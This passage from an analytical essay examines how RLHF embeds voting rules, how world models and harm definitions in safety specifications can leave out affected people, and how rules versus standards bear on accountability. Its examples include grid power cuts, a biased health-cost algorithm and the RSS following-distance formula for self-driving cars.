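where z is a randomly drawn response. The right side is y's Borda score. The left side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

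The Borda count also normalizes utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it averages, across people, how high each response ranks among all the responses by that person's own utilities. A strong preference and a weak one count the same if they span the same number of places in the ranking. In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by 0.1 for 80 percent of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 1 for the other 20 percent. Average utility rises by 0.12, but most users prefer an answer without the information, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

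Ignoring the strength of people's preferences can also be a protection, since Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. But it is impossible to tell from comparisons alone whether this condition holds, and no method can recover average utility from them in every case.

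The Borda count picks A from the four plans. The districts split on every pair except A and C, where District 2 prefers A and District 1 is indifferent. A therefore wins only because C is an option; without C, the other three plans tie. Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a similar result, in which adding an exact copy of one option changes the Borda winner. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so Halpern and colleagues warn that rewards can depend on how often each answer appears in the sample. Giving less weight to near-copies corrects this, but someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

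Steps that look like data cleaning can change the voting rule. Some developers replace the answers to each comparison with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites some experimental evidence from Ali and colleagues that rating scales, the handling of disagreement and the mix of people asked can all change how the trained model behaves.

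### When training overrides a unanimous preference

A real reward model cannot set the reward for each response independently, because it has to score responses nobody has rated. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of a response's known features. They assumed that each person's ranking also fits some weighted sum, and that training uses everyone's preference on every pair. Training minimizes a convex loss, a penalty whose growth never slows as the error increases. They proved that even when everyone prefers one response to another, the trained model can give the other a higher reward. The model can also contradict a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair.

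This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. If people disagree about responses that differ greatly, fitting those disputes can reduce the loss more than correctly ranking two similar responses, even when everyone prefers the same one. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof but say that it can be corrected. On a real dataset of people's preferences, their training method reduced violations of the two conditions by about 16 percent compared with standard training, so the failures also occur outside contrived examples.

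A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that the unanimity failure persists for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Under further assumptions, they ruled out the failure for reward models that are weighted sums if the comparisons are spread evenly over every direction in which responses can differ and the responses in every pair differ by the same amount. This suggests a remedy, because developers can choose which comparisons to collect.

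In Hollender and Kraiczy's model, the voters are written principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid toxic language", rather than people. A response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another can still get the higher reward. If a company published its full list of principles, readers would not learn from it that training can produce this result.

### The scale inside the critique

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility is lost by learning only from comparisons. Their measure, distortion, is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average that a method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person answers according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own, with a shared parameter β for how reliably answers follow utilities. If each person answers one question,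 then with enough options no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited data. At β = 5, a person picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99.3 percent of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. In the worst case, even the best method achieves only about 40 percent of the possible average.

The proof uses a small minority who value one option at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values that option at 0 and the others slightly above 0. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so no method can identify which option the minority badly needs. The 40 people with medical devices could be such a minority if the city asked residents only which of two plans they preferred.

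Standard RLHF does worse than the bound. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the chatbot close to its original behavior, as is usually the case. The proof, however, relies on comparisons of responses very different from those the chatbot normally produces. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, matches the bound. It looks for a mix of responses such that people would not, on average, prefer any other mix to it.

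These results depend on a common scale for people's utilities, which comparisons cannot provide. Averaging utilities between 0 and 1 assumes that one person's 1 counts the same as another's. Because everyone shares the same β, the model represents a person who answers decisively as having more at stake than one who hesitates, when she may only be more confident. So the finding that RLHF loses utility depends on a value choice, and someone who preferred the worst-off rule would measure the loss differently.

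*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) avoids part of the conflict by giving different groups different responses. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. But someone has to name the groups in advance, and groups cannot receive different responses when a single decision affects them all, such as a citywide power cut.

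### Who could notice the choice

Supporters of formalization can reply that every way of deciding weights people's preferences somehow. An engineer who picks B over A has in effect treated District 2's scores as worth at least 1.053 times District 1's, even if she never thought of it that way. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) argues similarly that the loss function AI developers choose already determines a voting rule. It proposes loss functions designed to match particular rules, so that developers choose the rule deliberately. Without voting theory, few people would have known that chatbot training contained a Borda count. Halpern and colleagues argue that describing RLHF as statistical estimation obscures the choice of rule, and that voting theory makes it visible.

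But a written scale helps only people who can see it. Suppose the operator uses the variance-scaled sum and publishes only the result, plan B. Residents of District 1 know that they have lost power, but they cannot tell that A lost by 0.023, that two other common rules would have rejected B, or that B won because a useless plan was on the list. A correct proof that B has the highest variance-scaled sum would not show any of this. The modeler or a regulator with access to the files could notice it, but only if they thought to try another scale.

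If the operator also published the districts' scores, a careful reader could work out that neither a plain sum nor the worst-off rule would have picked B, but not which rule did. If the operator published the rule and the full list of plans too, anyone with a spreadsheet could find the reversal in a few minutes. Publishing the winner under several scalings would make that calculation unnecessary.

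To check how a chatbot's training scaled people's preferences, an outsider would need the comparisons, the loss function and any rule for merging answers, and even those would not reveal how strongly people felt. The developer is better placed to detect conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of utilities for each response, then measured the share of the variation in utility that the response itself explained. The share was 0.89 for comparisons based on helpfulness and 0.77 for those based on harmlessness, but 0.53 when the two were mixed. A developer could run this check without knowing who gave which answer, and a low share would be a reason to ask whose preferences the single reward had overridden.

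A duty engineer who picked B by judgment might explain that District 2 has the hospital. People can argue about that reason, and it does not appear in the eight scores.

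## How the world model and the definition of harm limit what is checked

A world model can leave out a relevant fact, just as the districts' scores left out the hospital. The verifier works only with the variables in the model, so a harm the modeler left out cannot change the result.

### Two plans with one verdict

This limit follows from the way Dalrymple and colleagues define the components. In their formal definition, a specification takes a policy (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number. The world itself is not an input, and the rest follows in three steps:

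1. The world model describes each possible outcome x by the values of its variables, v(x).
2. The specification S turns those values into a verdict, S(v(x)).
3. If two outcomes x and y have the same values, then S(v(x)) = S(v(y)), whatever S is.

In the power-cut example, plan P leaves 40 people who depend on medical devices without power. Suppose an engineer who knows their addresses draws up plan P*. It cuts the same amount of energy in the same districts at the same hours but switches off different streets, so all 40 keep their power. The world model records energy by district and hour, so P and P* have identical values in it. Both plans pass a limit of 110 MWh and fail a limit of 90. Giving some districts more weight or counting fewer hours would not separate them either. A patients' group could win every argument about the 110 MWh limit and still not get a specification that ranks P*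 above P, because that would require changing the world model.

A model can predict every megawatt-hour correctly and still leave out the 40 people, so a more accurate model of the same variables would not help. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification". But if the specification mentions only energy, only effects on energy are relevant, and a model without device users meets the requirement.

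Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this kind of mistake the framing trap. A team falls into it when it tries to guarantee a social property, such as fairness, without modeling the whole system that is supposed to have that property. In a power cut, that system includes the grid, people's homes and the batteries in their ventilators.

Omissions are harder to find when an AI learns the world model from data. The patients' group could at least read the list of variables in a hand-written model, but some learned models compress their observations into an internal state that is difficult to audit. Others keep only what helps with a task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward yet differ in a fact needed to choose the safe action.

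### Comparing harm with a default

Even if the modeler adds the device users, the specification still has to define what counts as harming them. Computer scientists have proposed formal definitions that compare what happened with an alternative that someone has to choose.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken a default action:

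harm = expected value of max(0, U_default − U_actual),

where U is the person's utility. The maximum means that cases in which the person gained do not cancel out cases in which the person lost.

In one example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. The survival rates are equal, but doctors prefer treatment 1, and the definition of harm reflects that preference. Compared with no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it. A specification that only counted deaths would treat the two as equally good.

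Richens and colleagues leave the default to whoever applies the definition, and their examples show that this choice can change the amount of harm. Suppose a patient receives no treatment and dies. For a bystander with no duty of care, the default is to do nothing, so the harm is zero. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, the default is to give it. Withholding it lowers the chance of survival from 80 to 50 percent, an expected harm of 0.3 if survival counts as 1 and death as 0.

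Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. By this definition, an action harms someone if it leaves that person below the default level and an alternative action would, roughly, have led to a better outcome. Their example is a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default plausibly includes one, so the diner harms the waiter. Leaving no tip harms no one in a European country where nobody expects it. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the definition to measure how much harm an action does, but the amount still depends on the default.

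Beckers and colleagues object to measuring harm against a default action because an agent who takes the default can then never do harm. A doctor who followed the guidelines would count as doing no harm even if the drug caused a severe allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues would compare that case with no treatment instead, which again leaves the choice of comparison to whoever applies the definition. A grid operator that made its usual procedure the default could never harm anyone by following it, even if the procedure cut off power to the same 40 people every time.

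A default level of well-being can have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm as a starting point for safety specifications, and describe its default as the "expected or 'normal'" utility. In a neighborhood that loses power every week, a normal evening may include a power cut, so one more would not count as harm, although it would in a neighborhood with a reliable supply.

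Whether a system counts as causing harm also depends on which actions the model includes. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so it gives the system only two options, to carry on or steer into the safety fence. The car steers into the fence and injures the driver, Bob. If the default is that Bob is uninjured, the car has harmed him, but it has not "strictly" harmed him, because carrying on would have been worse. Bob replies that he could have avoided the crash if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, and Bob is right about his driving, the car has strictly harmed him.

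Beckers and colleagues leave this dispute open. They argue that people must make the causal structure explicit to have such a debate at all, and they regard the room for disagreement about the default as a feature. This is a good argument for formalization if Bob can read the model and propose the missing option. If only the manufacturer can do so, Bob may learn only that the car did him no strict harm.

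### The baseline in a safety specification

Suppose an AI proposes a plan with a 5 percent chance of a citywide blackout. The chance is 8 percent if the AI does nothing and 2 percent under the best available plan. A specification might reject as harmful any plan that makes a blackout more likely than the baseline does. The proposed plan is then harmless if the baseline is doing nothing, but harmful if the baseline is the best available plan.

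The example specification in Ammann's thesis for ARIA compares a plan's risk with the risk of doing nothing. This baseline is lenient wherever doing nothing is dangerous, and it can reward neglect. If the operator lets its power lines decay until doing nothing carries a 12 percent risk, a plan with an 11 percent risk will pass. Comparing each plan with the best available one would be stricter, but the result would depend on which plans somebody thought to consider.

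The wording also leaves open whether to compare total risks or individual cases, which a specification has to settle. A plan that lowers the risk of a blackout from 8 to 5 percent might prevent some blackouts and cause none. Or it might prevent blackouts that had a 7 percent chance of happening and cause new ones with a 4 percent chance, which also leaves a total of 5 percent. By the definition that Richens and colleagues use, only the second version does harm.

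An auditor would find it hard to check the comparison of individual cases, because it depends on what would have happened without the plan on the nights when the plan failed. Richens and colleagues note that this cannot be determined from outcome statistics alone. The journalists who investigated COMPAS needed only recorded predictions and outcomes, but an auditor here would also have to trust or rebuild the causal model.

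### When cost stands in for health

Sometimes a model includes a harm that the modeler has measured badly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, such as health or socioeconomic status, from the measurable quantity that stands in for it. Nobody can observe the construct directly, so choosing the quantity involves assumptions, and people who treat the two as the same tend to overlook mismatches between them.

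Some of these gaps are plain errors that people can recognize without debating values. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that counted claimants' wages over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. But people can also disagree about what a word such as "fairness" or "harm" means. Jacobs and Wallach argue for debating such disagreements openly as questions of value, because expressing them in mathematics makes them less accessible to the people affected.

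A health-care algorithm shows how much a proxy can matter. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind, using the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

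Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because of unequal access to care. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health disappeared. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

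Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients in the top 3 percent of each model's scores.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
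| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and each model predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. But the Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first target to the last. Doctors considered the scores when deciding whom to enroll, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

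Cost can pass some reasonable tests as a measure of illness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, lists several tests that Jacobs and Wallach describe. One is whether a measure correlates with other measures of the same thing, and cost does, since sicker patients generally cost more to treat. Another, content validity, is whether a measure captures every relevant aspect of the construct. Cost fails that test because it leaves out untreated illness.

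This case partly supports formalization, because the algorithm had a definite target, which let the researchers identify the flaw and propose a specific change. When they contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. The manufacturer had not yet put an improved version into use when the study appeared. *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI* identifies the company as Optum and reports that it later changed the algorithm.

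However, predicting cost was standard practice in the industry. The Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, and that test could not reveal the problem. Finding it required the algorithm's inputs and outputs as well as detailed medical records, which outsiders rarely have. The new target also involves a value choice, because someone has to decide how much weight to give health relative to cost, and patients have no obvious way to challenge that decision.

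### Harms that are hard to express

A modeler can add a missing variable or replace a poor proxy, but it is less clear what to add for a loss of dignity. Suppose the operator protects the 40 device users but makes each of them phone the control room and prove their condition before every power cut. The model could count and time the calls, but neither number measures the humiliation of having to plead for electricity. Asking people to rate their humiliation from 0 to 10 would bring back the problem of comparing different people's scores. Selbst and colleagues argue that the meaning of such concepts depends on context and procedure and remains open to dispute. They call the belief that a formula can fully capture that meaning the formalism trap.

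Slow changes in institutions are hard to check for a different reason. Councilors might gradually stop asking whose electricity is cut because every plan comes with a proof, while engineers forget how to run the grid by hand. No single shortage would do measurable damage, so each evening's plan would pass. A longer time horizon would catch some slow harms, such as cutting off the same district in every shortage for a year. The choice of horizon causes similar trouble in Britain's formula for allocating livers, which counts only five years. But a longer horizon would not help with effects that nobody knows how to measure or predict. In the thesis, Ammann asks whether institutions can govern the new technology without losing the channels that keep them broadly aligned with people's interests. He treats this as a problem for research on institutions and does not propose a specification for it.

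### What an explicit model offers

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to critics who think the world is too complex to model. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. Abandoning the model would not protect the 40 device users, and it would leave no list of variables to inspect. A duty engineer might not know about these users, and an AI system trained on human ratings might ignore them because none of the raters had thought about ventilators.

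They also recommend conservative modeling. Where modelers cannot predict something, such as how people will behave, the world model can allow a range of possibilities, and the verifier has to check the specification against all of them. If the model included device users but nobody knew where they lived, it would have to allow for one on any street. Under a specification that protected them, no plan could cut off a street until the operator had checked it for device users, which would give the operator a strong reason to find out where they lived. But if the model contains only energy, the range of possibilities covers uncertain demand and supply, and the device users are still missing.

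Run-time monitoring has a similar gap. Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking, while the system operates, for signs that the world model is inaccurate, with a backup system ready to take over. Under plan P, the meters could show the energy flows that the model predicted while the ventilators ran out of battery. A monitor might raise the alarm if it were connected to emergency calls, but someone would have to think of that in advance. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and then requiring it to pass verification again, which may do more for accountability. Each renewal could give patients' groups a chance to ask for changes to the model, if the operator had to listen to them.

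An explicit model therefore makes omissions easier to find, but someone still has to look for them. A list such as "energy demanded, energy delivered, line capacity, power available" can be entirely accurate without indicating that ventilators are missing. A nurse who visits the 40 people at home might quickly notice this gap, which an expert in verification might never see. Publishing the list in plain language would help most if people with similar knowledge to the nurse's read it, but they may not bother if they think the proof already covers everything that matters.

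Researchers are working on tools for such audits. One goal in Ammann's thesis is software that helps people examine specifications by bringing up edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a tool called AEquity on the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found. With only 1,024 records, the tool could help select the least biased of three targets: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. But it can compare only recorded outcomes, so if the hospital had kept data on costs alone, the tool would have had no better target to select.

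General-purpose AI could help find what nobody has recorded. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to criticize proposed specifications and to generate cases where two specifications give different results. If asked who might suffer in a power cut, a current language model would very probably list people on home ventilators. The operator could then add them to the world model, unless its contract allowed only the vendor to make such changes.

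## What legal theory says about precise rules and vague standards

Legal theorists have long debated how much the law should settle in advance, and much of that debate applies directly to formal specifications. The verifier accounts for ventilators only if someone puts them in the world model before the power cut, while a court can hear about them afterwards.

### When a law gets its content

A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is settled. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires when it judges what someone has already done.

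*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) explains that precision is a separate matter. A more detailed rule can avoid many of the mistakes people often complain about, where a rule forbids harmless conduct or permits harmful conduct. The 110 MWh limit ignores ventilators partly because it is so simple, and a second condition could protect the people who use them. The timing is harder to fix because somebody has to think of that condition before the shortage.

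A rule's content is decided in advance, so it usually costs more to write than a standard but less to apply. Drivers don't have to guess how a court will rule, and the court has less to work out. If a rule costs an extra £1 million to write and saves £200 each time someone applies it, it pays for itself after 5,000 applications. On Kaplow's analysis, rules are therefore better for situations that recur often, and standards are better for rare or varied ones. A self-driving car that checks its distance from the car in front ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, too many for a court to rule on individually.

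A formal specification is an extreme kind of rule. With an ordinary rule, a police officer can let off a speeding driver who is rushing to a hospital, and a judge can interpret an unclear word. A verifier can do neither, so the modeler has to define every term and write in every exception beforehand. An experiment in which programmers automated a speed limit showed that this can involve a lot of discretion even when the rule looks complete.

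Rules help accountability because everyone can debate them before they bind anyone. With a standard, a judge decides what it requires in each case, and has to hear the people involved and give reasons, which another court may review. This is closer to what Bovens means by accountability. But the judge gives reasons only after someone has been hurt, and gives none if the parties settle privately. The judge also may not be accountable to voters.

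### Turning "keep a safe distance" into a formula

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has converted part of the duty of care into mathematics. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes the result, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as one interpretation of that duty and points out that the meaning of "reasonable care" changes as courts decide cases. RSS fixes a meaning in advance so that engineers can prove that a car complies.

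Its first principle is not to hit anyone from behind. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes some time to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates until it does. It then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative, where

- v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
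- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is its maximum acceleration during that time,
- b is the minimum rate at which it then brakes, and
- B is the maximum rate at which the front car brakes.

Suppose two cars are traveling at 30 meters per second (about 67 miles per hour), with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 31 meters and reaches 32 m/s before it brakes, then needs another 128 meters to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 meters. The gap must therefore be 31 + 128 − 56.25 = 102.75 meters. If b is 6, the rear car's braking distance falls to about 85 meters and the gap to about 60 meters.

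The table also gives the number of cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if every car were 5 meters long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| Rear car's minimum braking, b | Front car's maximum braking, B | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 60 m | 1,660 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 103 m | 1,000 |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 114 m | 910 |
| 4 m/s² | No limit | 159 m | 660 |

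As with the weight on device users, measurement can't settle how much congestion a wider gap is worth, or how much sudden braking a motorcyclist behind the car should have to cope with.

The parameters also affect who is to blame for a crash. In RSS, a car is responsible if it fails to respond properly once the gap becomes unsafe. With b = 4, a car following at 80 meters should already be braking, but with b = 6 it may carry on. If the front driver brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid a child and B is 8, the rear car may hit the front car despite doing everything RSS requires, and a court might well still blame the rear car.

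Outsiders have been able to check the formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents formal safety proofs for cars traveling in the same direction and toward each other. An engineer at a car-parts company found a small error in the original derivation and posted it on LinkedIn, and *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) gives a corrected calculation. Supporters of formalization hope for this kind of scrutiny, but the error was in the physics, and nobody can find a mistake of that kind in the choice between 4 and 6.

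### Who sets the number

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set the parameters, because these parameters determine what drivers may assume about one another. Later descriptions are less definite about who decides. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) attributes the values to traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", which developers can adjust to what a society expects. Someone still has to translate those customs and expectations into a specific figure in m/s².

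Part of the work has gone to IEEE, a professional association that writes technical standards. Its standard 2846, from 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider. IEEE's working group directs readers to a page where they can buy it. A later recommended practice (IEEE, 2024) offers approaches for finding the values. These documents could help a developer justify B, the braking of the car in front. But b describes the developer's own car, so a list of assumptions about other road users doesn't cover it.

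The working group's officers came from the industry. When the chair left for a new position at Intel in June 2022, IEEE (2022) named an acting chair from Waymo and a secretary from Uber. They have relevant expertise, but voters can't remove them. If no regulator sets b, the company that makes the car chooses it.

### Britain keeps the standard

Britain has so far kept a standard for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making them at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improving road safety overall. The secretary must consult businesses, road users and road safety organizations, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. Until then, the government cannot authorize any vehicle under the Act. Later revisions get less scrutiny because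 they take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarizes the 80 responses to an initial call for evidence. Only 15 came from individuals, and none came from disability groups. A few respondents wanted more democratic scrutiny of how officials would apply the statement.

In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft safety principles for self-driving vehicles and invited comments from anyone, with or without technical knowledge. The draft requires the vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent drivers. The department rejected a higher standard because it might delay the vehicles and their expected safety benefits, and would go beyond planned international regulations. The standard is a value choice, but the department stated it in ordinary language, gave its reasons and asked the public whether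 it agreed.

The department also declined to set a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. It expected too little driving in Britain to produce statistically significant results in the near term, and noted that collision figures arrive too late to help with an initial authorization. These are good reasons not to rely on a target for outcomes, but weaker reasons not to set a following distance, which inspectors could check on a test track.

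Members of the public in six workshops moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, but often found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. One principle requires a vehicle to adapt to road and weather conditions and "maintain safe margins". A developer could argue that a margin of either 60 or 103 meters meets this requirement.

The consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). As of early December, the government does not appear to have published a final statement. It expects the full regulatory framework to be in place by late 2027, according to a summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

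### The democratic uses of vagueness

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein, who later co-wrote the argument that algorithms expose trade-offs, defended leaving some disagreements unresolved. He argued that people with incompatible principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case, and that they can also accept an abstract phrase while disagreeing about what it requires. Such agreements let people keep their deepest beliefs and let the law change as opinions do.

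A cycling group and a car manufacturer could both accept a law requiring "careful and competent" driving, even if the group wants a gap of 103 meters and the manufacturer wants 60. A formula would require them to agree on a number first, and if they couldn't, there might be no law. They might compromise on 80 meters, the group because it prevents crashes and the manufacturer because it reassures customers. A formal specification therefore rules out vague requirements, but people can still support the same requirement for different reasons.

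The economist Diane Coyle and the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller apply a similar concern to government algorithms. In *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020), they observe that having to state an objective may expose trade-offs policymakers had left implicit. Coyle adds, in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, that in politics it is often possible, and even desirable, to avoid spelling out conflicting aims.

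Coyle's example is the algorithm that assigned school grades in England in 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. It was meant to prevent grade inflation at each school, which conflicted with fairness to individual pupils. Pupils who had worked hardest to overcome disadvantages were bound to suffer, and the government abandoned the grades within days. Coyle notes that officials had not announced beforehand that they aimed to prevent grade inflation, and that if they had, statisticians might have warned them of the consequences. So the case is also an argument for stating objectives early. The Bennett School (2020), a public policy institute in Cambridge, recommends stating and justifying the objective and letting people challenge individual decisions.

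Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" is vague and that a quantitative threshold cannot settle what it should mean. They discuss a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition system, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with arrest photos. The system wrongly matched 28 members, 40 percent of whom were people of color. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than recommended for such a sensitive use. A higher threshold would reduce false matches, but it would not settle whether to judge the system by how well it works for paying customers or by how well it protects the public.

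Dobbe and colleagues' remedy is to give people ways to object while developers design, train and use a system, and to keep open the option of not building it. Amsterdam's Participation Council had a chance to object but could not stop the welfare model. Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to help resolve the vagueness and to be able to reopen the question later.

### Who decides when the law is vague

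The main reply to these arguments is that a vague norm leaves the choice to whoever applies it. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes this point about the written principles that some AI developers use. An instruction to be "helpful and harmless" names two aims that can conflict, so the system has to decide which comes first in each case. Spizzirri also criticizes formal objectives, and sees the danger in any specification, verbal or mathematical, that people can no longer revise.

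The benefits of a standard depend on who applies it. A judge who decides that 60 meters was too close has to explain why, and the losing side may be able to appeal. An engineer who enters b = 6 to satisfy "safe margins" makes much the same decision, but may never have to explain it to anyone outside the company. If a neural network has learned its following distance from human driving, there may be no number to question.

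In *Technological Due Process*, Citron showed that government programmers can acquire this power even when the law already consists of fairly detailed rules. A US agency that wants to make a new rule usually has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. But programmers alter rules when they translate them into code, and Citron argues that the public, elected officials and the courts cannot review these changes. The code then determines who receives a benefit, so the programmers have in effect made policy without the usual procedure.

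One of Citron's examples is Colorado's benefits system, which made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions about Medicaid, food stamps and welfare after its launch in 2004. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) says that wrong rules in such systems come more often from mistakes or inattention than from intent, and that missing audit trails made the decisions hard to challenge. Citron proposes testing the code for departures from the law, rather than relying only on individuals to contest their own cases.

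A formal specification would make that test easier, because an auditor could compare the code with a precise statement of what it should do. But the test would only confirm that the code uses the specification's value of b, whether that is 4 or 6. A British developer might change that value in a software update, while a change to the words "safe margins" would have to go before Parliament. The department has yet to consult on the details of authorization, so it is unclear whether the developer would need anyone's approval to change b.

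## Which choices are technical and which are political

To hold anyone accountable for a specification, people need to know which of its numbers involve value choices. Parliament could not vote on every number in a self-driving car's software, and a vote on many of them, such as the car's stopping distance on a wet road, would make no sense. Philosophers, regulators and lawyers have been arguing about how to identify such choices since at least the 1950s.

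### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments even when they answer purely factual questions. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

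The argument also applies to evidence about an AI system. Suppose the grid operator runs its AI through 299 independent simulated shortages without a blackout. It can then say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a blackout in each shortage is below 1 percent, because a system with a 1 percent chance would get through all 299 with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. For 99 percent confidence it needs 459 tests without a blackout, but the operator cannot use statistics to decide which level of confidence to demand.

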